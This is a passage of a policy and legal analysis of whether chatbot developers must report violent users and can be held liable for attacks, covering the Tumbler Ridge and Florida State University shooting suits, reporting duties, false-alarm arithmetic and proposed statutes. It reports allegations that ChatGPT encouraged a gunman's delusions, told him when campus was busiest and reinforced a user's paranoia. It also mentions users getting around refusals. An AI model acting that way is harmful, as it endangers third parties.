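But a narrow rule leaves out users whose accounts are flagged by software if nobody acts on the flags. Lior describes a lawsuit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide after becoming attached to Google's Gemini chatbot. The father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. Lior thinks that many flags could be enough to create a duty. If so, companies would need to have people review repeated flags promptly, a modest form of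 compulsory monitoring.

The therapist analogy fits a user like Van Rootselaar in June 2025, whose messages several employees had read and worried about. By then the company had specific knowledge about one person, as a therapist does. The analogy gives little support to a duty to search for dangerous users among everyone else.

### Reporting duties that already exist

Giansante argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that other industries that manage serious public risks can't choose their own reporting thresholds. Banks must report suspected money laundering, for example, and health professionals have reporting duties when a patient seems dangerous. The table compares four existing duties, two American and two European.

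| Duty | What triggers it | Who receives the report | Penalty for failing to report | Does it reach chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks' suspicious-activity reports | The bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction, usually of $5,000 or more, involves crime | FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury | Civil fines, and criminal penalties for wilful violations | No |
| US reports of child sexual abuse material | The provider has actual knowledge of an apparent offence | The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) | Up to $1 million for the largest providers, if they repeatedly and wilfully fail to report | Yes, in practice |
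| Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act | A hosting service becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Police or judicial authorities in the country concerned | Set by each country, up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Only if the chatbot counts as a hosting service |
| Article 14(5) of Regulation 2021/784 | A hosting service becomes aware of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life | Authorities in the country concerned, or Europol and a national contact point if the country is unclear | Set by each country | Not private conversations |

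Banks report events that have already happened, and a transaction has an amount, a date and two parties. The law also requires banks to check who their customers are. FinCEN, like its Canadian counterpart, stands between the banks and the police, so a weak report doesn't have to lead to a police visit. A developer reporting a violent conversation would be predicting what someone might do, and might have only an email address to identify the user.

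Chatbot companies have a duty to report child abuse material, and they can send these reports in very large numbers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews them and sends them on to law enforcement. But these reports don't depend on a judgment about what the user intends. American law also doesn't require companies to search for such material, only to report what they find.

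Article 18 of the Digital Services Act comes closest to what supporters of a statutory threshold want. It covers likely future crimes as well as past ones, requires only a suspicion, and doesn't mention imminence or ideology. If the account OpenAI reviewed had belonged to a European user, the employees who wanted to call the police would presumably have had this kind of suspicion.

It's unclear whether Article 18 applies to a chatbot. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at their request. ChatGPT keeps a user's past conversations, which sounds like hosting, but its main function is to write answers. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the act, so it appears to accept that the act covers at least some of what it does, though not necessarily that Article 18 covers private chats.

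Article 14(5) is much narrower, because the regulation it belongs to doesn't cover private chats. Even on a public platform, it wouldn't require a report about a school shooter with no ideological cause. It also requires the threat to be imminent, the same requirement that left the Tumbler Ridge case unreported.

### A hypothetical example with a billion users

Any reporting duty that relies on automated detection has to deal with false alarms. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot in a year and 100 of them are planning an attack. Software reads every conversation, flags 99% of the planners, and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and they assume better accuracy than real software is likely to have.

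*True flags = 100 × 99% = 99*

*False flags = 999,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000,000*

Only about one flagged user in 10,100 is a planner. If the company reported every flagged user, the police would receive about a million reports, and only 99 would be about planners.

Suppose human reviewers then send 90% of the planners they see, and 1% of the harmless users, to a team of specialists such as psychologists and former detectives. That team keeps 90% of the remaining planners and 5% of the remaining harmless users.

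| Stage | Planners left | Harmless users left | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | About 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the software | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,100 |
| After the first review | 89 | 10,000 | 1 in 113 |
| After the specialists | 80 | 500 | 1 in 7 |

Human review would remove most of the false alarms. At ten minutes a case, the first review would take about 167,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 100 full-time employees, which a company with a billion users could afford. After the second review, police around the world would receive 580 reports a year, and one in seven would concern a real planner, a rate many detectives would welcome.

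Each stage also misses some planners, and by the end the company has failed to report 20 of the 100. If one of those 20 carried out an attack, journalists might learn that an employee had read his messages and closed the case. A company that loosened its criteria to catch more of the 20 would report more harmless people to the police.

Real results would probably be worse, because the calculation assumes that errors at each stage are independent. A fantasist who writes convincingly enough to fool the software may well fool a reviewer too. The false alarms would also fall mostly on people who write about violence for a living and people whose illness gives them violent thoughts.

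However, "harmless" is too simple a label for some of the 500. A person who isn't planning an attack may still be in a crisis and need help, though not necessarily from an armed officer.

OpenAI has recently made more than 200 referrals a quarter. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, not far from the 580 in this example, so it is clearly not forwarding every flag. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether its threshold is too high or too low without knowing how many of those referrals led the police to a real danger.

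### Over-reporting and the loss of privacy

Diab objects to a legal duty to report mainly because AI companies lack the context to judge a threat. Professionals who assess dangerous people find it hard even when they consider a person's history, access to weapons and state of mind, and a company has only "fragments of language". If the law punishes a company for staying silent but not for raising a false alarm, the company will report whatever looks doubtful, and the police will have to sort through those reports with staff they need for other investigations.

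A report to the police may establish little about whether a threat was serious. In August 2026, Anthropic alerted the San Francisco police to a user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to own a rifle. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him. He may have been telling the truth, but Anthropic had good reason to report such a message.

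But Diab's point about context also supports part of the opposing case. In Tumbler Ridge, the police knew about the guns and the hospital stays, and OpenAI had the conversations, but neither had all of this information. A company that can't interpret a threat by itself has some reason to pass it to people who can, if it sends few enough cases for them to look at each one properly.

Privacy advocates worry more about companies scanning conversations than about reports to the police. Geist, in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, compares a chatbot conversation to a private message because only the provider can see it. An earlier Canadian bill on online harms exempted private messaging and did not require companies to search proactively for most harmful content. The government had added those protections after critics attacked a 2021 proposal for monitoring and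 rapid reports to the police. Geist sees little difference between a chatbot prompt and the same words in a search box or an email, and he thinks they deserve the same protection. He would start with a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. Canada's Bill C-34 later took a similar approach to referral thresholds.

The civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes called a law forcing companies to build a surveillance system "probably a bridge too far", while acknowledging that the concern about mass-casualty attacks is hard to dismiss. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman (2026), in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, that once governments can demand personal information, they will always find another reason to want it. Sharon Polsky, who leads the Privacy and Access Council of Canada,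 asked in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

Lior warns that an overly broad duty to report could encourage companies to watch their users for the government's benefit, and in some situations might violate the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits government searches. A duty to report only what a company has already found is easier to defend than one that requires it to search.

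**Fantasy and mental illness.** According to the families' complaint, ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar that having violent thoughts without intending to act on them was more common than people realise, and she replied that she enjoyed hers and sometimes thought about acting on them. ChatGPT's answer is probably sensible for most people who confess such thoughts. If developers reported everyone at the first confession, they would bring the police to many frightened or unwell people who had done nothing wrong. Waiting for a reply like hers would be more accurate, but reviewers would have to read more of an intimate conversation to find it.

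Diab expects users to change what they say, or stop talking, if they think any remark could lead to a police report. Someone with violent thoughts might then lose a place to talk himself out of them, and the company would lose the warning. This is plausible, but OpenAI has publicly described its referrals since at least February, and the companies have released nothing to show whether users have become more guarded. Careful planners have the strongest reason to hide, so a well-known reporting rule could do more harm by making ordinary users less candid than good by uncovering real plots. The effect depends largely on how rare people think the reports are.

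### The case for a threshold set by law

Supporters of a statutory threshold reply that companies already read these conversations. Taylor Owen, who advises the Canadian government on online safety, agrees that the privacy concerns are legitimate. But he told Osman that monitoring is "already happening, in the absence of regulation", and that the public doesn't know who does it or on what terms. A law could require some reports and also limit which conversations employees may read and what they may pass on. Owen's reply doesn't address Younes's concern about companies that don't yet monitor, since a badly written duty could force them to start.

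Eby wants one national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. He told the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation that a consistent standard was "the only way to hold these companies accountable". The Tumbler Ridge case gives him a good argument. OpenAI wrote its own threshold, decided the case fell below it, changed the threshold on a date it hasn't disclosed, and then announced that the same case would now qualify. Nobody outside the company had a say in these decisions. Giansante adds that when companies face no consequences for setting a threshold badly, they have more incentive to do nothing.

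A consistent threshold could still be a poor one. Laidlaw supports bringing chatbots under online safety law, but she warned in February that a statutory baseline probably wouldn't differ much from the policy OpenAI already had. Legislators trying to protect privacy would tend to choose words such as "credible" and "imminent" for the same reasons the company did. She thinks a law should cover serious concerns that aren't imminent without requiring companies to report every suspicion, which she calls "just not workable", and she says such a law is really hard to draft.

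Some people propose putting an intermediary between the company and the police. One option is an independent body of trained threat assessors that would receive companies' reports and forward the serious ones. In the hypothetical example, it could take over the specialists' stage and apply the same criteria to every company. Diab accepts that this might reduce over-reporting and make someone clearly accountable, but objects that companies would still be scanning millions of private conversations to supply it with reports. The Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner has proposed a bill under which a judge would decide whether the authorities may see personal information. A judge offers stronger protection than a company's policy team, but may be too slow if the danger is only hours away.

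Diab prefers voluntary standards that governments, companies, police and mental-health experts develop together. OpenAI has made commitments of this sort, including a direct contact for the Canadian police. Such standards can change quickly as people learn what works, but they depend on companies' continued goodwill and don't bind a developer that declines to take part.

A company also has options between banning a user and calling the police. OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause the accounts of users who keep returning to the subject. Since July, it has told parents who have linked their accounts to a teenager's when it deactivates that account over violence. These measures harm a wrongly suspected user much less than a police visit would, so a company can justify using them on weaker evidence.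 They suit a teenager whose parents can help, but they are much less effective against an adult who has a weapon and has decided to use it. A ban alone may only make him more careful with his next account.

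## Who is legally liable when a user carries out an attack

After an attack, victims or their families may sue the developer. In pending American suits, they claim that OpenAI was careless, that ChatGPT was a dangerous product, or that the company helped the attacker. No ruling reported by early December 2026 decides whether OpenAI is liable.

### The pending cases

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at Florida State University. Prosecutors have charged a student, Phoenix Ikner. Chabba's family sued OpenAI in federal court on May 10, 2026. According to *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026), the family alleges that ChatGPT talked with Ikner for months about guns and mass shootings, encouraged his delusions and told him when the campus would be busiest. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public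 sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting. A widow has responded that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Press reports describe no ruling on the motion. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports that a survivor filed a separate suit in August.

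Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and is separately conducting a criminal investigation of the company over the university shooting. The civil suit, filed on June 1, accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and failing to warn users of its dangers. In September a federal judge returned the suit to state court (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling settled only where the case will be heard. Uthmeier then asked for an order halting OpenAI's development work (Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). No charges against OpenAI have been reported in the criminal investigation.

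Families of seven Tumbler Ridge victims sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in California in April. On September 2, 30 more people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued on September 21. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley's order of December 3 concerned the secrecy of the chat logs, not liability.

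In a similar suit involving a single victim, the estate of a Connecticut woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's paranoid beliefs before he killed her and himself. The estate has to prove much the same things as the families of massacre victims, because negligence law has no separate category for mass-casualty attacks.

### Whether the developer owed the victim a duty

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty may be the hardest for victims of an attack to prove. American law generally doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime unless there is a special relationship, such as the one between therapist and patient in the Tarasoff case.

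OpenAI relies on this rule in the Tumbler Ridge suits. It argues that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss weeks before the unredacted text became public on December 7, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

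The claimants' best answer is that OpenAI was more than a bystander. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of court-made law, someone whose own conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. A company whose product helped a gunman plan may have created such a risk. This argument fits the Florida State University case, which is mainly about what ChatGPT told the accused gunman.

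It gives less support to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police about Van Rootselaar. The families need a court to extend the therapist's duty to companies that have reviewed a user's threats, as Lior proposes. They could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty by monitoring its users. Courts sometimes require people who volunteer to protect others to do it carefully, but usually only if their carelessness increased the danger or someone relied on their help. Reliance would be hard to show here, because the people of Tumbler Ridge didn't know about the monitoring.

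### Whether the developer was careless

A developer breaches its duty if it fails to take reasonable care, but the law doesn't require a safeguard to work every time. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests over 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times, and it accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. The figures could help OpenAI show that it designed the model with care.

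The figures could also help the families. If software refused one person's requests 1,800 times, a jury might ask why the company didn't look at her account again. OpenAI can reply that an automatic refusal doesn't alert any employee to a user, and that it didn't know she had opened a second account. The figures don't include how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered.

OpenAI has since said that under its revised criteria it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The families want a jury to hear this, but Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence. The rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to fix problems. It wouldn't cover a change OpenAI made before the shooting on February 10, so whether the jury hears about the change could depend on its date, which is undisclosed.

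### Whether the developer caused the harm

The victim must first show that the harm would probably not have happened without the developer's carelessness. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI can argue that anyone can find out when a campus is busy. The Chabba family also alleges months of encouragement, which is harder to dismiss as public information, though it is also harder to prove that the encouragement changed what the gunman did.

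In *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026), the journalist Brenna Owen reported British Columbia's claim that one call to the police could have prevented the attack. To win damages, the province would normally have to show that a call probably *would* have prevented it. That depends on what officers who already knew the shooter would have done with her messages.

OpenAI also says that Van Rootselaar disliked ChatGPT's newer versions, said she would use another model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If so, it is harder to argue that ChatGPT's later answers caused the attack. But her switch has little bearing on whether OpenAI should have reported her in June.

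Even if a developer's carelessness contributed to an attack, a court may decide that the attacker's deliberate crime relieves the developer of liability. The crime usually doesn't do so if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord had let security lapse in an apartment building where criminals were already attacking tenants, and an intruder then attacked another tenant in a hallway. The appeals court held the landlord responsible because better security would have reduced the risk of this kind of attack.

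*James v. Meow Media* (2002) had the opposite outcome. A 14-year-old boy shot and killed three students at a Kentucky school, and the victims' parents sued companies whose video games, film and websites he had used. The appeals court found that the companies couldn't reasonably have foreseen his attack, and that his decision to kill broke the chain of causation anyway.

A claim can fail even when the attack was foreseeable. After a gunman murdered 12 people at a Colorado cinema in 2012, victims sued the owner over its security. A federal judge first ruled that a jury could find the attack foreseeable. In 2016 he dismissed the case because the gunman's elaborate planning so outweighed any lapse by the cinema that no reasonable jury could call the lapse a substantial cause.

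A developer that knows nothing about a particular user resembles the video game companies, although its product responds to him personally. Once its employees have read his threats, the developer is closer to the landlord. OpenAI therefore has a weaker causation defence for the account it reviewed in June 2025 than for the one it says it didn't know about, unless the families can show that it should have found the second account.

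### How much the developer would pay

The amount a developer owes depends heavily on where the case is heard. In California, a careless defendant pays only its share of the blame for losses that have no market price, such as pain or the loss of a child's company. Suppose a jury values those losses at $10 million and puts 95% of the blame on the gunman and 5% on the developer. The developer would owe $500,000 for those losses, but it could still owe all of the medical bills and lost earnings.

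Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that a negligent business could not reduce the damages it owed by shifting blame to the gunman who shot a customer. The legislature has since changed this rule for owners and operators of property, but the change may not cover a chatbot company. On the same figures, such a company could owe the full $10 million.

To win punitive damages in California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. If the defendant is a company, a senior person must have committed, authorised or ratified the wrong, so the dispute over who decided not to call the police is especially important. Bond reports an allegation that Altman ratified the decision. OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account of how it was made.

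The Tumbler Ridge families sued in California partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. Their lawyers said the largest punitive award in Canadian history was $1.5 million, according to The Canadian Press' *Tumbler Ridge families sue Altman and OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia. It argues that they involve the province's policing, mental-health care, firearms rules and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Moving the cases would probably reduce what OpenAI could owe, but the company might lose some American defences, since a Canadian court would ordinarily apply Canadian law.

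### Whether a chatbot can be a defective product

Product liability lets victims base their claims on the chatbot's design instead of the company's behaviour. In many states this liability is strict, and victims can sue even if they never bought or used the product.

A developer's first defence is that a chatbot supplies information, which isn't a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. The appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book. The court in *Meow Media* took the same view of the ideas in games and films.

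Claimants answer that they object to how the software behaves. A federal judge in Florida accepted a version of this argument in 2025, when she let Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide proceed. She treated the Character.AI app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The companies settled in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

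After an attack, a claimant might allege that the chatbot's design was defective because it kept helping after a user revealed a violent purpose. The claimant usually has to show that a safer design was feasible, and could point to rival chatbots that refuse more often. California's rule favors claimants more, because once they show that the design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer could then argue that a stricter chatbot would refuse novelists, students and security staff.

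A failure-to-warn claim against the company makes less sense after an attack. Chabba could not have avoided the shooting by reading a warning on a chatbot that someone else was using, and a warning to the gunman would only have described a danger he already intended to cause.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as "the publisher or speaker" of material that comes from "another information content provider". If one user defames another on a social network, the victim can sue the author but usually not the network. The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information".

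The protection therefore depends on who created the text. The Chabba family argues that OpenAI did, because ChatGPT composes its answers instead of storing what other people wrote. OpenAI could argue that the model recombines text written by others and that the user's prompt determines the result. But the statute's words "in part" make that argument difficult, because a company can share responsibility for creating something. During argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond what Section 230 protects, but the Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting the statute. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who sponsored the statute, have also said it doesn't cover generative AI.

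Under the statute's wording, a developer probably has no immunity for advice its model composes. It has a stronger claim to immunity when a chatbot only reproduces a passage from someone else's website. A separate company that builds an app on the model might also claim immunity, because the text came from "another" provider, the developer. If that claim succeeded, the two companies would have different liability for the same answer.

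Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over a service's design. In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media after her lawyers focused on the services' features instead of users' posts. Even where Section 230 applies, it does not protect against federal criminal charges.

### What a developer would have to know or intend

The First Amendment can limit damages as well as criminal punishment. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. The judge in Garcia's case said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to decide that they did. If the answers are protected, four existing rules show how much protection a developer might have.

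In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader whom Ohio had prosecuted for advocating violence. He had suggested at a filmed rally that his followers might take revenge on the government. The Court held that a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A developer that trains its model to refuse violent requests has no such aim, and an attack that takes weeks to plan is rarely imminent. Developers would therefore almost always win if every claim had to pass this test.

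In 1993 a hired killer followed a published manual for contract killers to murder a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. The families sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding the murders. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), an appeals court let the case go ahead because the manual contained detailed instructions rather than the abstract advocacy that *Brandenburg* protects. Paladin later settled.

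To get a ruling on the free-speech question, Paladin took the unusual step of conceding, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended criminals to use the book to commit murder. The court suggested that the First Amendment might require this kind of intent for liability, and could protect a publisher who merely foresaw misuse. A developer of a general-purpose chatbot would not concede such intent. The case is a greater threat to someone who removes a model's refusals and advertises the result to people planning violence.

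In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided terrorism by letting Islamic State recruit and raise money on their services. A victim's family had sued after an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. The Court found that the companies had treated the group like their billions of other users, and that the family had not connected the services closely enough to that attack. It held that failing to remove users did not amount to knowingly giving substantial help.

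The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting. They can distinguish *Taamneh* by alleging that ChatGPT responded directly to the shooter's violent plans. But OpenAI has admitted that its employees closed her account after reading her messages, and it says nobody knew about her second account. Unless the evidence contradicts that, the plaintiffs will find it difficult to prove that OpenAI knowingly helped her. Negligence fits their allegations better because it doesn't require knowledge of the plan.

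**18 U.S.C. 842(p)**, a criminal law that Congress passed in 1999, forbids people to teach or distribute information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction if they intend someone to use it for a federal crime of violence, or know that the particular recipient intends to. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The law doesn't cover advice about a shooting with an ordinary gun.

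A user might tell a chatbot that he wants to bomb a building and get an answer before any employee sees the conversation. The model can't be convicted because it isn't a person, and prosecutors would struggle to show that the company knew what he intended. They would have a stronger case if employees read his statement and knowingly let him keep asking about explosives.

| Rule | What the developer must know or intend | When a developer might meet it |
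|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It should have foreseen the harm | It ignored a known weakness or a serious warning about a user |
| Strict product liability | Usually nothing about the attacker | Its design was defective and caused the harm |
| *Brandenburg* | It aimed to incite imminent crime | Almost never |
| *Paladin* | It intended its instructions to help criminals | It built or sold a model for that purpose |
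| *Taamneh* | It knowingly gave substantial help | Its employees knew of a plan and kept helping |
| 842(p) | It intended a violent federal crime, or knew the recipient did | Its employees let a known bomber keep getting instructions |

Florida's criminal investigation faces the same problem of intent. To convict someone of helping with a crime, Florida prosecutors ordinarily have to prove that the person meant the crime to happen. In September Uthmeier said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes, according to News Service of Florida's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). His proposal suggests that existing law may not cover everything he wants to punish, though that doesn't rule out charges under existing law. In *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*,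 the lawyer Rinkerman considers it too early to tell whether other states will follow Florida's aggressive approach.

### Bills that would remove liability

While these cases proceed, some legislators want to protect developers from the largest claims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, also called SB 3444, would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" if it met three conditions:

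- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- it published a transparency report when it released the model.

A developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's requirements or agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. OpenAI backed the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill has since stalled, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22.

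The shield would cover fewer attacks than its supporters or critics might assume. It applies only to critical harms, which must cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. They must also involve a CBRN weapon, or criminal conduct by the model "with no meaningful human intervention". The shootings at Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University did not come near 100 casualties. Even a much larger shooting would probably not be covered, because the user chose and carried out the attack.

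The wording leaves a developer some room to argue otherwise. The conduct can include aiding and abetting a crime, and no employee takes part when a chatbot answers a question, so a developer could claim that the model aided the gunman without human intervention. A court would have to decide whether the user's part in the conversation counts as intervention, though the natural reading is that it does.

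Supporters of a liability shield can argue that claims from one disaster could bankrupt a careful company, and that fear of this might keep useful models off the market. A shield also gives developers a strong reason to publish their safety plans, and it lets them know in advance what standard they will be held to. Juries, by contrast, judge a developer's precautions after a catastrophe, when almost any missing one looks obvious.

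The main objection is that publishing a protocol doesn't make a model safe. The bill lists what the protocol must describe but doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so a developer could write weak rules and follow them. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people examining safety systems are "the same people who make money from it." The bill would let those people write the protocol that protects their company from lawsuits.

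SB 3444 would also produce an odd result for victims. Suppose a developer's carelessness, short of recklessness, helps someone carry out a chemical attack. Victims can sue the developer if the attack kills or seriously injures 99 people and causes less than $1 billion in damage, but the developer may owe nothing if the number reaches 100. American law also limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, but unlike SB 3444, it provides a common fund for victims, which reactor operators must contribute to in addition to carrying insurance.

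The federal RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers that publish certain technical information from some suits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their AI. It wouldn't protect them from suits over help their AI gave a gunman. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) takes the opposite approach to SB 3444 by providing for suits against developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It could also make a business that substantially changes a model liable as if it were the developer.

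## Ways to draw the line in policy

A court can review a conversation afterward to judge whether the developer was careless, but a legislature that wants a stricter duty has to choose in advance what triggers it. The trigger could be, for example, the attacker's cause, the help a model gives, the number of people who might die, or something the user does. That choice determines which attackers the duty covers and which innocent people it burdens.

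Most current proposals follow one of six designs. Some apply when a developer tests a model before release, others apply to live conversations or particular users, and one creates no special category.

### Terrorism as a named risk

The simplest change is to add terrorism to the severe risks in developers' frontier safety frameworks. A developer planning to release a powerful model would then have to test whether it helps terrorists, and decide beforehand what result would delay the release.

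Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism supports this design. He wants developers to measure willingness and uplift separately because the two failures need different remedies. If a model complies but gives useless answers, developers need to improve its refusals before a more capable version replaces it. They also need to guard against people who get around the refusals of a model that usually refuses but could provide substantial help. A single average score could make the two models look equally safe. Hadley also wants terrorism specialists to write the tests and publish the results.

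Heath also wants regular red teaming on terrorism, with testers publishing some findings and keeping the most sensitive ones private. Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst, argued in Breaking Defense that developers should hire specialists in conventional weapons and consider how likely an attack is as well as how bad it would be. He notes that the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people and the Boston Marathon bombing far fewer, and attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can help with. But the attackers also differed in training, materials and targets, so the comparison can't show how many more people a better-informed attacker would kill.

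Jonathan Hall, Britain's terrorism-law reviewer, has made a similar case. He said developers need "some horrible little 15-year-old neo-Nazi in the room with them" when they design safeguards, according to a summary by OODA Loop.

### Thresholds for uplift and casualties

A duty could instead begin when a model adds more than a set amount to a person's ability to plan or carry out an attack, whatever the motive or weapon. The developer would then have to strengthen its safeguards or delay the release. OpenAI already uses such a threshold for biological and chemical weapons. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, wants governments and companies to concentrate on the "operational middle ground", where AI helps extremists with routine problems. Her findings support measuring how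 much a model helps with attacks that use ordinary weapons, though she doesn't propose a numerical threshold.

Measuring uplift precisely enough would be expensive. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at 10 percentage points and runs a trial with a harmless planning task. Of the volunteers without a chatbot, 10% succeed, and of those with one, 25% do. The measured uplift is 15 points, but chance affects the result. With *n* people in each group, the usual 95% margin of error is

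*1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ n + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ n)*

With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 25 points, and the regulator couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. With 400 in each group, the range narrows to about 10 to 20 points, which is barely enough to tell. Testing each model would then take 800 volunteers, and a developer may release several models a year.

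A casualty threshold is easier to write into a statute. California and New York use one in their definitions of catastrophic risk, though they combine it with conditions about the weapon or the model's own conduct. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, also defined catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage, but didn't require that they come from a "single incident", as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. Without that requirement, ten shootings that each killed six people could together pass a threshold of 50 deaths.

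With either wording, a developer would still have to guess the death toll in advance, and a regulator would have trouble proving that the guess was too low.

### Help with a specific attack

Under a conduct trigger, the duty begins when a user has shown signs of violent intent and asks the chatbot to help with a specific target and method. No topic is off limits by itself. Once the duty begins, the chatbot would have to stop helping, and the company might have to get an employee to review the conversation.

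On December 3, 2026, the coalition Prosecutors Against Gun Violence asked ten companies and platforms for something close to this. The letters had 21 signatories, including all five New York City district attorneys, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The coalition wants chatbots to refuse to help with gun crime. If a user expresses interest in firearms and shows violent or suicidal intent, it wants the chatbot to switch to a "crisis protocol" that the user can't undo by claiming to be role playing. It also wants people to review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental-health crisis teams.

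The prosecutors also want each company to publish its firearms policies in one place. In their letter to OpenAI, they ask the company to audit its safeguards throughout the model's life, according to *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026).

The letters have no legal force, and early press reports included no reply from any of the companies. OpenAI answered related criticism in June, after Florida sued it over two shootings. It said that its models had repeatedly encouraged the accused gunmen to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with police (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). This response did not address the request for a crisis mode that stays on.

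The coalition's request covers more than terrorism, since it applies to someone with no ideology and to someone who might kill only himself. But it depends on an interest in guns, so a person planning to use a knife or a car might not activate the crisis mode. If the mode stayed on for the rest of the conversation, a user who threatened violence could not turn it off by calling the threat fiction, but it would also frustrate a novelist whose suicidal character owns a gun. Letting her start again in a new conversation would also let an attacker avoid the restrictions.

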